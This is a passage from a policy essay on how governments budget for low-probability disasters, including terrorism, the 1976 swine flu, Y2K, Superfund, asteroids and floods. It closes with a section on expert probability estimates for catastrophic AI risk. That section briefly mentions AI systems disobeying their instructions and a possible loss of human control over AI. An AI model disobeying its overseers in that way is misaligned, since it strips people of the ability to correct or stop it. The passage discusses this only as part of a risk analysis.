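The verdict therefore depends on the number in the calculation that is hardest to know. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing nuclear attacks, and that most of the budget went on protection against much smaller ones. This is a good answer, because much of that protection, such as screening shoes at airports, does little to keep a terrorist from buying uranium. The general budget is therefore unlikely to have cut the nuclear risk by anything like 45 percentage points.

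Critics can also object that attacks were rare because the spending deterred them. The break-even test already counts deterred attacks, so the question is whether there could have been enough of them. Nobody can count the plots that people never began. But Mueller and Stewart argue that even if every plot exposed in the United States since 2001 had succeeded, the damage would have fallen far short of what the spending needed to prevent. They add that Britain, which seemed to face a greater threat at home, spent less than half as much in proportion. (Insurance premiums, which they also cite as evidence of low risk, are a weaker guide because the government had promised to cover the largest losses.)

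Comparing terrorism with ordinary crime also suggests overreaction. By 2008, by one count the paper cites, homeland security spending exceeded spending on all crime by $15 billion, although Muslim extremists had committed only about one in 5,000 American homicides since September 11. The crime figure appears to include only federal spending, and states and cities pay for most policing, so the gap is less striking than it sounds.

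The early spending is easier to defend than the later spending. In late 2001, intelligence agencies thought there might be 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States, and New York's mayor expected dozens of attacks. A cautious official could reasonably have paid for a great deal of protection on that basis. By 2005, the FBI had not found a single true al-Qaeda cell in the country, yet the budget kept growing when officials should have cut it back.

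### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind reported a rule that seems to explain this attitude. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard a briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda. The same group had reportedly offered to help Libya, according to London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*. In a passage Suskind read aloud in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

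Cheney had a point about small probabilities, since even a chance below 1 percent can sometimes justify action, as ABC News' *Who's Counting* notes. If a nuclear attack would cost $5 trillion, as Mueller and Stewart estimate, removing a 1 percent chance of one is worth $50 billion. Treating the attack as certain makes removing that chance seem worth $5 trillion, a hundred times as much. It also makes further intelligence nearly worthless, because evidence that lowers the chance from 40 percent to 2 percent would not change the response.

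Like a strong precautionary principle, the rule can also count against acting, because a war meant to stop a weapons program might itself have a 1 percent chance of provoking a worse attack. In practice, officials chose which threats to apply it to. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) notes that the administration did not treat every 1 percent threat as a certainty. Suskind's account is therefore better evidence of how officials justified their boldest decisions than of how they set budgets.

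### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, a new influenza virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One died, 13 others fell ill, and perhaps 500 caught the virus in all. The virus resembled the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Within weeks, President Gerald Ford proposed vaccinating the whole population. Congress provided $135 million, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn. The pandemic never came, and health officials stopped the program in December because the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal.

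The next health secretary commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg to write a history of the decision, *The Swine Flu Affair*. They found that most of the government's scientific advisers had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent. None said so at the time, because they considered such figures personal judgments, not scientific facts. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When David Mathews, the health secretary at the time, asked for the probability, an official told him it was "unknown."

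Mathews took this to mean that the chance was more than zero, which he thought was enough to require action. He then wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". In five days, a chance that most of the advisers put at no more than one in five had come to be stated as a certainty. Anyone who had heard "2 to 20 percent" would have found that sentence much harder to write, so in this case the missing number probably did help to exaggerate the danger.

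Buying the vaccine was still defensible, even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2 percent, as the most skeptical advisers estimated. Suppose a pandemic much milder than that of 1918 would have killed 50,000 Americans, and vaccination would have saved 30,000 of them. At a 2 percent chance, the program would save 600 lives on average, at $225,000 each, or roughly $1.3 million in today's money. US agencies routinely pay several times that to prevent a death.

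Making the vaccine and using it were separate decisions, but Sencer's memo combined them. The manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks because they had to order eggs to grow the virus in, but nobody had to decide on injections until the autumn. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. He thought doctors should be "conservative about putting foreign material into the human body". The others did not pursue his question. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their history, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that a second outbreak could have been the trigger for vaccination.

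Such a trigger would have used the information that arrived over the summer. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent in March, and that a coming pandemic had a 90 percent chance of causing another visible outbreak by October. When none appeared, the chance of a pandemic should have fallen to about 1 percent. Even a 1 percent chance might outweigh a rare side effect, which later studies estimated at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. But a stockpile would have kept much of the protection without exposing anyone to the vaccine. Sencer's staff objected that air travel would spread the flu faster than clinics could respond. Some skeptics in the states later claimed that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a new outbreak, but that might have been too slow for the first cities affected.

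### The year 2000 fault

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s, companies and governments searched for the fault and repaired or replaced the programs. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion nationally, and worldwide estimates ran to several hundred billion. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the United States briefly lost information from some spy satellites.

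This case is the hardest to judge, because we would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been slight. Unlike a terrorist attack or a pandemic, the fault had a known date, and engineers could test for it in advance by setting a system's clock forward. These tests found errors in payroll, billing and banking programs. But nobody could estimate whether thousands of small failures would combine into a large one, or how many chips inside pumps, lifts and power stations would stop working.

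The American repairs cost about 1 percent of one year's national output, so they were worthwhile if ignoring the fault would have cost more. A loss that large was credible for a country whose banks and utilities ran on old software. Some of the money also bought new computers that firms would soon have needed anyway.

The best evidence that some Y2K spending was wasted is that few of those who did little had serious trouble. Italy and Russia started late and spent little, and many small businesses around the world did almost nothing. The economist John Quiggin used such evidence to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary and that organizations could have left less important systems alone until they failed. But countries that started late generally depended less on old mainframe computers, and they could use corrected software that others had already paid for. Their experience is therefore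 better evidence against the last round of checks than against the first. It was probably sensible to repair critical programs but not to certify every office machine and minor device.

### Superfund

Congress created the Superfund program in 1980 to clean up hazardous waste sites, after residents of Love Canal, in New York State, discovered that their neighborhood stood beside a chemical dump. According to Viscusi, estimates of the total cost by the mid-1990s ranged from $20 billion to $30 billion, with private companies paying about half.

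*The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) examined 150 sites for which EPA chose a cleanup in 1991 or 1992. It combined the agency's measurements of chemicals with data on the people living nearby, and estimated that the sites would cause 731 cancers over 30 years if left alone. One site in Sunnyvale, California, accounted for 652 of them. Cleaning up all the sites would cost $2.2 billion, an average of about $3 million per cancer averted, which seems reasonable. At the median site, however, the cost was $384 million per cancer averted.

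If EPA had cleaned up only the sites where averting a cancer cost less than $100 million, it would have spent about $620 million and averted 726 of the 731 cases. Cleaning up the remaining sites would avert the other five cases for more than $1.5 billion, or about $300 million each.

EPA did calculate probabilities here, but it used cautious assumptions that compounded. Estimates like these look precise, yet they can lead to overspending as easily as having no estimate can. The agency's analysts assumed that people drank two liters of contaminated water a day for 30 years, when the averages were 1.4 liters and nine years. Those two assumptions alone raise the estimated risk almost fivefold. The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reports that the agency also counted risks to people who might one day live on a site, although only 14 of the 150 sites had residents.

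In *The Superfund Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Katherine Probst objected that Viscusi and Hamilton compared the full cost of cleanup with the cancers averted and little else. At old mines, which are among the most expensive sites, the main danger is often nervous system damage from lead. Later research supports her. In *Superfund Cleanups and Children's Lead Exposure*, Klemick, Mason and Sullivan found that cleanups lowered the risk of elevated blood lead by 8 to 18 percent among children living within two kilometers of lead-contaminated sites. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011) found a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of birth defects near sites before cleanup.

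Probst also defended EPA's concern for the most exposed individual, since a rule that counts only total cases may leave a few families beside a dangerous dump. That concern justifies protecting people who live near a site, but it is a poor reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars per cancer prevented among people who may never move there. In 1995, EPA itself began to base cleanups on likely future land use. Many of the expensive cleanups were mistakes given what officials knew at the time, but those at sites contaminated with lead may have been good value, even though they look wasteful when judged by the cancer figures.

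### Dread, publicity and blame

Sunstein calls one explanation for such spending *probability neglect*. When a bad outcome arouses strong emotion, he argues, people think about the outcome and hardly consider how unlikely it is. The standard evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published in 2001 as *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

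| Threat | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, the students' payments rose 18-fold for the money but by less than half for the shock. The questions were hypothetical, and dread may not fully explain the difference, because people can multiply $20 by a percentage more easily than they can multiply pain. The students knew the odds exactly, so if officials react to terrorism as the students did to the shock, a precise estimate of the danger might change their budgets very little. Gregory Treverton, a RAND analyst whom Mueller and Stewart quote, saw a similar reaction from the public. When he told audiences that their chance of dying in a terrorist attack was essentially zero and that they should do nothing, they were hardly satisfied.

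Probability neglect concerns how an individual thinks about risk. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Sunstein tried to explain how fear spreads from person to person. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. Press coverage supplies examples, and each person who sounds worried gives others a reason to worry. Some doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, which makes the alarm look unanimous. Activists and officials who understand this process can encourage it. Kuran and Sunstein's leading example is Love Canal, where they considered the evidence of harm to health weak compared with the alarm.

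They chose that history because it fit the theory, so it can't test the theory. A later study, Viscusi and Hamilton's *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, comes closer to a test. Across 130 Superfund sites, the level of risk that regulators aimed for depended largely on local politics and on biases in judging risk, including a tendency to react to whatever comes easily to mind. Regulators treated risks to hypothetical residents the same as risks to actual ones. But Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund*, which studied 110 sites, reports that EPA weighed benefits against costs as far as the law allowed. In 1986 Congress had told the agency to prefer permanent cleanups to cheaper ways of containing the waste. If a cascade explains much of the expense, it probably influenced Congress before EPA saw the sites.

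The swine flu decision shows a cascade inside a government. When Mathews's staff first heard about the virus, their meeting turned to family stories about the 1918 pandemic. Mathews then sent colleagues and the President copies of a new book on that pandemic, although nobody in those conversations had learned anything more about the virus at Fort Dix.

The same episode offers clearer evidence of fear of blame. One official warned Sencer how it would sound if people died and the public learned that the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Mathews said that no politician could tell voters afterward that the odds had been too low to bother. A member of Ford's circle, expecting Sencer's memo to leak, called it "a gun to our head". These are recollections, but several participants gave similar accounts.

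In counterterrorism, as the journalist James Fallows put it, the incentives "work only one way". Nobody can prove that a politician who wanted more security was wrong, but any attack will seem to be the fault of one who wanted less. An experiment in *A Policy Maker's Dilemma* (2011), by Peter McGraw, Alexander Todorov and Howard Kunreuther, suggests that officials are right to expect this blame. Reminders of an attack's low probability affected which threats people wanted to fund protection against beforehand, but not whom they blamed once they believed an attack had occurred.

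But voters may forgive restraint more readily than officials expect. Mueller and Stewart point out that Ronald Reagan withdrew US troops from Lebanon after a 1983 bombing killed 241 of them, and won reelection the next year. Fear of blame may therefore explain why politicians feel they must do something, but it does not require them to spend $75 billion.

Recent events made most of these hazards vivid: the September attacks, the death at Fort Dix or the discovery at Love Canal. The year 2000 fault had no such event, but its fixed date made the failure easy to imagine and the work impossible to postpone. Each case also had someone to blame. Polluters could be made to pay for Superfund sites, and company directors who ignored the computer fault could expect lawsuits. These examples are famous because the spending was large, so they cannot show how often a vivid event leads to overspending.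 Estimating that would also require counting the alarms that officials did not act on.

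## Whether the missing number or something else explains the spending

If officials neglect hazards because nobody can estimate their probability, we would expect them to spend less on those hazards than on similar ones with good records. Testing this requires looking at hazards that attracted little money as well as the famous cases. The table sorts US examples by whether experts could estimate the probability and by how much the government spent. "Low" means the government passed up precautions that specialists had good reason to think were worth their cost. "High" means it paid for most of what they proposed, or more. These are rough judgments, since specialists tend to want more money for their own field.

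| Hazard | Could experts estimate the probability? | US spending on precautions | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, 2008 | Yes | $3.3 million | Low |
| Asteroids, 2026 | Yes | $304 million requested | High |
| Floods, earthquakes and other natural disasters, 1985–2004 | Yes | $195 million a year | Low |
| Very large volcanic eruptions, early 2020s | Roughly | $30 million to $40 million a year for all volcano monitoring | Low |
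| Natural pandemics, 2019 | Partly | $675 million in grants to states and cities | Low |
| Engineered pathogens, 2001 | No | About $600 million for civilian biodefense | Low |
| Engineered pathogens, after 2001 | No | More than $4 billion a year | High |
| Terrorism, 2009 | No | $75 billion more than in 2001 | High |
| Year 2000 fault | No | About $100 billion in total, public and private | High |

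Four of the five low entries are for hazards with at least a partial estimate, and three of the four high entries are for hazards with none. The claim predicts the opposite. Spending on asteroids and engineered pathogens also rose from low to high, even though experts' ability to estimate the probabilities had not changed.

### Asteroids

Astronomers estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters and the asteroids themselves. By the early 1990s, they had worked out that one a kilometer across, large enough to threaten harvests worldwide, hits every few hundred thousand years. Congress asked for a survey of these objects in 1994, the year a comet struck Jupiter, and NASA adopted it as a goal in 1998. In late 2004, astronomers briefly estimated a nearly 3 percent chance that Apophis, a newly discovered asteroid, would hit the Earth in 2029. The next year, Congress told NASA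 to find at least 90 percent of nearby asteroids 140 meters or more across by 2020. But it provided no money, as Dreier (2019) notes in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. By January 2019, astronomers had found only 40 percent of these asteroids.

Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which lobbies for space exploration, reports in a conference paper that NASA's annual spending on planetary defense rose from $3.3 million to $137.8 million in 15 years (Dreier, 2023). The increase began when NASA found another use for its asteroid surveys. President Obama had set a goal in 2010 of sending astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA had to find a suitable one. In *The Space Advocate* (Dreier, 2023), Dreier concluded that "saving humanity wasn't enough" and that the program had needed a short-term use to win funding.

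By 2011, the surveys had found more than 90 percent of the kilometer-sized asteroids near the Earth, and none of them was on course to hit it within a century. Most of the budget increase therefore came after the estimated probability of a global catastrophe had fallen.

The current budget pays mainly for one spacecraft. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defense, of which $266.3 million was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids. NASA expected the total to drop to $81 million by 2028, so the present level of spending may not last beyond the telescope's launch. In May 2026, a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope in the following year's budget (American Geophysical Union, 2026). The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* reports that the White House also kept funding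 it while cutting research across the board.

### Floods and earthquakes

Experts have long published probabilities for floods and earthquakes. Federal maps show where the chance of a flood is at least 1 percent a year. The US Geological Survey has put the chance of a major earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043 at 72 percent.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in about 3,100 counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, which included flood control, hazard planning and emergency training.

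Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1 percent over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Because a levee lasts for many years, they also projected later savings. Assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year, each dollar saved about $15 in total.

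This estimate is imprecise. Statistical error alone allows a total return of about $3 to $27, and the next project may do less good than the average one. But even $3 would be a good return, and other work suggests that preparedness saves more than it costs. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of $13 saved per dollar.

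Voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. If relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in that county. The same increase in preparedness spending brought no detectable gain, and the estimates make a gain of more than about 0.1 points unlikely. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Money for public work such as clearing debris had no detectable effect.

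Healy and Malhotra doubted that shortsightedness was the reason, because spending in the year before an election had much the same effect on votes as spending over three years. This shows that voters do not favor recent spending, but they may still give little weight to a levee that might not face a flood until long after the election. Voters also did not seem to be crediting the wrong president, since even projects that began and finished within one presidential term won no votes.

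Voters may like prevention but not notice it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans and found that 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent would put relief first. When respondents rated imaginary governors, spending more on prevention raised support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief, even though respondents read that taxes would rise and other programs would be cut. Voters also approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention, about the usual rate for referendums.

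These findings are compatible with the election results because the survey told people what each governor had done, while real voters see relief on the news and may never hear about a stronger levee. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) offers a less hopeful explanation. In its model, voters are fully rational but cannot observe politicians' motives. They know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they reelect them anyway and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

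None of these explanations depends on a missing probability. In fact, the government was moving money toward terrorism, a hazard with no estimated probability. In the three years before the 2004 election, it spent 53 cents per person on preparing for natural disasters, down from $1.41 before the 1988 election. Grants to fire departments, mostly for terrorism, came to about $3 per person. Funding for preparedness remains insecure. In April 2025, the Federal Emergency Management Agency canceled its main grant program for reducing disaster damage in advance. In December, a federal judge ordered the agency to restore it.

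### Volcanoes, pandemics and engineered pathogens

The volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani wrote in *Nature* in 2022 that the chance of an eruption this century like Tambora's in 1815, which ruined harvests as far away as Europe and North America, is about one in six. They pointed out that governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars on asteroids but have no comparable program for the global effects of eruptions. The US Geological Survey's volcano program mainly monitors American volcanoes.

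Their estimate implies an annual probability of about 0.18 percent. If such an eruption would cost the world $1 trillion, the average loss would be $1.8 billion a year. A program costing $100 million a year would be worthwhile if better warnings and food reserves reduced the damage by 6 percent. Nobody can prevent an eruption the way a spacecraft might deflect an asteroid, which explains some of the gap in spending. But a missing probability does not explain the gap, because experts have at least a rough estimate for large eruptions, and by that estimate they are far more likely than large impacts.

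Records of natural pandemics go back centuries, but the world has changed over that time. In 2021, Marco Marani and colleagues used four centuries of data on epidemics to estimate that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2 percent chance of starting each year. Federal grants that help states and cities prepare for health emergencies had fallen from more than $900 million a year in the early 2000s to $675 million in 2019. Congress then spent more than $4 trillion on the response to COVID-19 and its economic effects.

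In September 2021, the White House proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, or at most about $9 billion a year. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had put the US cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion. A 2 percent annual chance of such a loss means an average loss of $320 billion a year, so the plan would have been worthwhile if it reduced that loss by 3 percent. If the probability were only 0.2 percent, the plan would have had to reduce the loss by 29 percent. Congress never provided most of the money. The budget for the national medical stockpile grew from about $700 million in 2020 to nearly $1 billion in 2023, but in August 2025 the health department canceled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. If anything, the estimates had improved since 2019, but political interest had faded.

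Engineered pathogens show the opposite pattern. In 2001, nobody could say how likely a biological attack was, either before or after someone mailed anthrax spores that killed five people. Yet civilian biodefense spending rose more than sixfold within about a year. The government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, although the virus no longer existed outside laboratories. Officials spent much less on checking who was ordering synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker earlier, and left that largely to companies. They favored protection against the agents they already feared, even though they had no probability of an attack with any of them.

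### Four rival causes

Spending could also be low because there has been no recent event, the benefits are spread over everyone, the payoff would come after the next election, or no organized group is asking for the money.

| Cause of low spending | What it explains better than a missing probability | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| No recent event | Little for eruptions and, before 2020, pandemics; the rise in biodefense after 2001 | Little for floods, which happen every year; heavy spending on the year 2000 fault |
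| Benefits spread over everyone | Little for flood and earthquake preparedness, while relief to individuals wins votes | Heavy spending on counterterrorism, which also protects everyone |
| Payoff after the next election | Little for eruptions and earthquakes; heavy spending on the year 2000 fault, which had a fixed date | The present asteroid budget |
| No organized constituency | Little for asteroids until human spaceflight needed the surveys | The rise in biodefense within months of the anthrax letters |

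Recent, dramatic events best explain the sudden changes in spending. At least one damaging natural disaster struck 95 percent of counties in the three years before a typical election. Healy and Malhotra found that heavier damage brought a county more relief spending but not significantly more preparedness spending. But the year after Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Experts had already called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" before the storm.

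Such concern may also fade. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees and flood pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2 percent called hurricane protection their top concern. The first question allowed two answers, so the true decline was probably smaller.

The best explanation for the steady preference for relief over prevention is that relief has identifiable beneficiaries. A farmer who receives a check after a drought knows who sent it, but no one can identify the people a levee will save. This cannot be the whole explanation, because institutions also spend money on counterterrorism, which protects people who will never know it. Fear of attack and blame may have outweighed the lack of identifiable beneficiaries in that case.

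Distant payoffs and weak constituencies are harder to tell apart, because a hazard that rarely strikes can produce both. Officials have little reason to act before an election, and few companies or victims have a reason to organize. The asteroid budget is the best evidence that constituencies matter, because NASA's surveys received more money once they helped human spaceflight, even though they would protect the Earth no better than before. But a constituency is easy to find in hindsight, since any large program creates contractors and staff who want it to continue.

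The missing probability is a plausible explanation for only one of the five low entries, engineered pathogens in 2001, and the absence of a recent attack explains that entry at least as well. A missing probability could still reduce spending somewhat where other pressures matter more.

### Why a few cases cannot settle it

Four causes, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and there are only nine entries, so almost any theory can fit them if its author chooses which causes mattered in each entry. The entries also differ in how much damage the hazard would do and how well money can reduce it, so they do not meet the definition of neglect, which requires comparing hazards that are alike in both.

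A random sample would at least prevent analysts from choosing convenient examples. The best model comes from a debate over whether Europe regulates more cautiously than the United States, in which each side had cited cases that suited it. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, collected 403 published lists of risks, merged the duplicates, and drew 100 at random from the resulting 2,878 environmental, health and safety risks.

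For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently gave each risk a score of +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. They then agreed on a joint score and weighted it by their confidence. The average was 0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them, and neither differed significantly from zero. Europe became slightly more cautious relative to the United States after about 1990, but the shift was no larger than if three to six of the 100 risks had gone from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

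The scoring was not precise enough to detect a small difference. The two researchers' averages differed by 0.10, more than either estimate of the difference between Europe and the United States. The study compared written rules, not enforcement, and gave minor and grave risks equal weight. It is therefore good evidence against a large general difference in caution, but it provides little evidence about catastrophes. *The Reality of Precaution*, a later book by several of the same researchers, also found that Europe and the United States both apply precaution to some risks and not others, according to Fabry and Garbasso (2014).

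On 67 of the 100 risks, one side of the Atlantic had stricter rules than the other for at least part of the period. Scientists on both sides could read much the same evidence, so missing probabilities cannot explain most of these differences. Hammitt and colleagues did not record which risks had an estimated probability. Researchers could add that information to the sample and check whether regulators were slower to act on risks that had no estimate.

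Frequent hazards produce both the data needed to estimate their probabilities and the recent disasters that make people demand protection. So even if a large random sample showed that governments spend more on hazards with good estimates, the reason might be the disasters rather than the estimates.

### Following one hazard over time

A better test would follow spending on a single hazard before and after a credible estimate appears, since the possible damage, the people at risk and the available precautions would stay much the same. The estimate should make the probability more certain without raising it. Suppose experts' figures of 0.1 and 2 percent average 1.05 percent, and new research then establishes that the probability is 1.05 percent. An agency that had used the average has no reason to change its budget, so if spending rises anyway, the lack of a credible estimate was probably holding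 it down. If the research instead establishes 2 percent, spending should rise because the danger is greater than the agency thought.

The test also needs a similar hazard for comparison, one with no new estimate. Suppose spending on both hazards starts at $20 million and, over ten years, rises to $50 million for the hazard with a new estimate and $35 million for the other. The estimate may then account for $15 million of the increase. Researchers should choose both hazards before looking at the budgets, and repeat the comparison in several countries. They should also exclude cases in which a disaster prompted the research. This rules out hurricane models, which insurers adopted because of Hurricane Andrew.

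The closest natural example may be the Cascadia fault, which runs off the Pacific coast from northern California to Vancouver Island. Until the 1980s, geologists disagreed about whether it produced great earthquakes. In 1987, evidence from buried marshes showed that it did, and researchers later used Japanese tsunami records to date the last one to January 1700. By 2012, researchers estimated a 7 to 12 percent chance that the whole fault would rupture within 50 years. No great earthquake had struck the region in the meantime.

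Oregon tightened its building code in the 1990s, and in 2002 its voters approved borrowing to strengthen schools and emergency buildings. But the state did not commit more than $200 million to this work until 2015, four years after an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people in Japan. The new evidence had made the estimated danger higher as well as more certain, so the case cannot show the effect of certainty alone. Still, the long delay suggests that a credible estimate is not enough to secure large sums quickly.

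## Whether catastrophic AI risk can be given a probability

Geologists could estimate the chance of a great Cascadia earthquake because earlier ones had left evidence in the form of buried marshes. There are records of some kinds of harm from AI but not of others, so researchers can estimate the probability of only some of them.

### Harms with a record and harms without one

Fraud, cyberattacks and faulty advice happen often enough to be counted. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The total does not separate out crimes that involved AI, but forecasters can extrapolate from it. The institute asked AI experts to forecast losses in 2031. The median forecast was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion, only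 about 50% higher, if it progresses rapidly. The risk of faulty advice is even easier to estimate, because an insurer can test a chatbot before covering it.

A record of small harms is a poor guide to very large ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended the trend in deaths from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, but if the trend curved down very slightly, the chance would be at least 1,000 times lower. This method would work even worse for AI, because the data come from today's systems, which are a different technology from the one people fear.

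Mass-casualty misuse, such as an engineered epidemic, is an intermediate case. Biologists know something about pathogens, past outbreaks and the skills an attacker would need. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, mostly with doctorates, for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities by early 2026. The institute also found that the experts underestimated what models could already do, so the higher figure may have been more relevant. Researchers can test how much a model helps a novice, but not how many people want to start an epidemic.

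A catastrophic loss of human control over AI has no precedent, and there is no accepted theory of it. Tests can measure how often a system disobeys its instructions, but not whether disobedience would grow into a disaster that nobody could stop. The probability of such a catastrophe clearly cannot be estimated, and the same is mostly true of AI misuse that causes mass casualties.

### Expert estimates from 2025 and 2026

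Experts have estimated probabilities for catastrophic AI risks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds, so that they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 percent if nobody added new safeguards. With practical safeguards, the average estimate stayed above 10 percent for five risks.

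The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 defined a catastrophe much more strictly, as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's panel has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 1,400 members of the public, according to an earlier announcement by the institute.

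| Source | Event | Deadline | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities, the most severe of the 24 risks | 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity, after slow progress | 2030; 2100 | 0.08%; 2% (medians) |
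| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, after rapid progress | 2030; 2100 | 1%; 10% (medians) |

Much of the variation comes from different definitions of catastrophe. A $100 billion loss is a catastrophe in the study by Saeri and colleagues but only a "smaller-scale" event in the institute's survey. At the 2025 rate, losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would total more than $100 billion in five years, with or without AI.

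Differences in definition do not fully explain the gap between the two panels' estimates. The institute's experts also gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Combined with the 62 percent, that implies a chance of about 16 percent by then. This is lower than the 21.5 percent that the other panel gave for a single risk by 2030, although it should be higher, because fifty deaths is a far lower bar than a million. Averages run higher than medians when a few people give very high answers, and Saeri and colleagues also counted damage to institutions, but the two panels probably disagree about the risk itself.

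The 18 risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps design a bioweapon could count under several headings. If they were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

Estimates of the chance of extinction vary even more. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, with no deadline specified. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their average was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

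Individual researchers' estimates are also hard to compare because they can cover different periods and assume different conditions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A 50 percent chance spread evenly over 20 years is about 3.4 percent a year, but over 200 years it is about 0.35 percent a year, and the two rates could justify very different budgets.

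AI systems give much more similar answers. In November 2026, Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, so their agreement adds little evidence.

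The wording of a question can affect probability estimates more than expertise does. titotal describes a survey in which college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2 percent. A follow-up first showed respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the blank in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. Experts' answers might vary less with the wording, but anyone who uses such an estimate should know how the question was worded.

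### The argument against using these numbers

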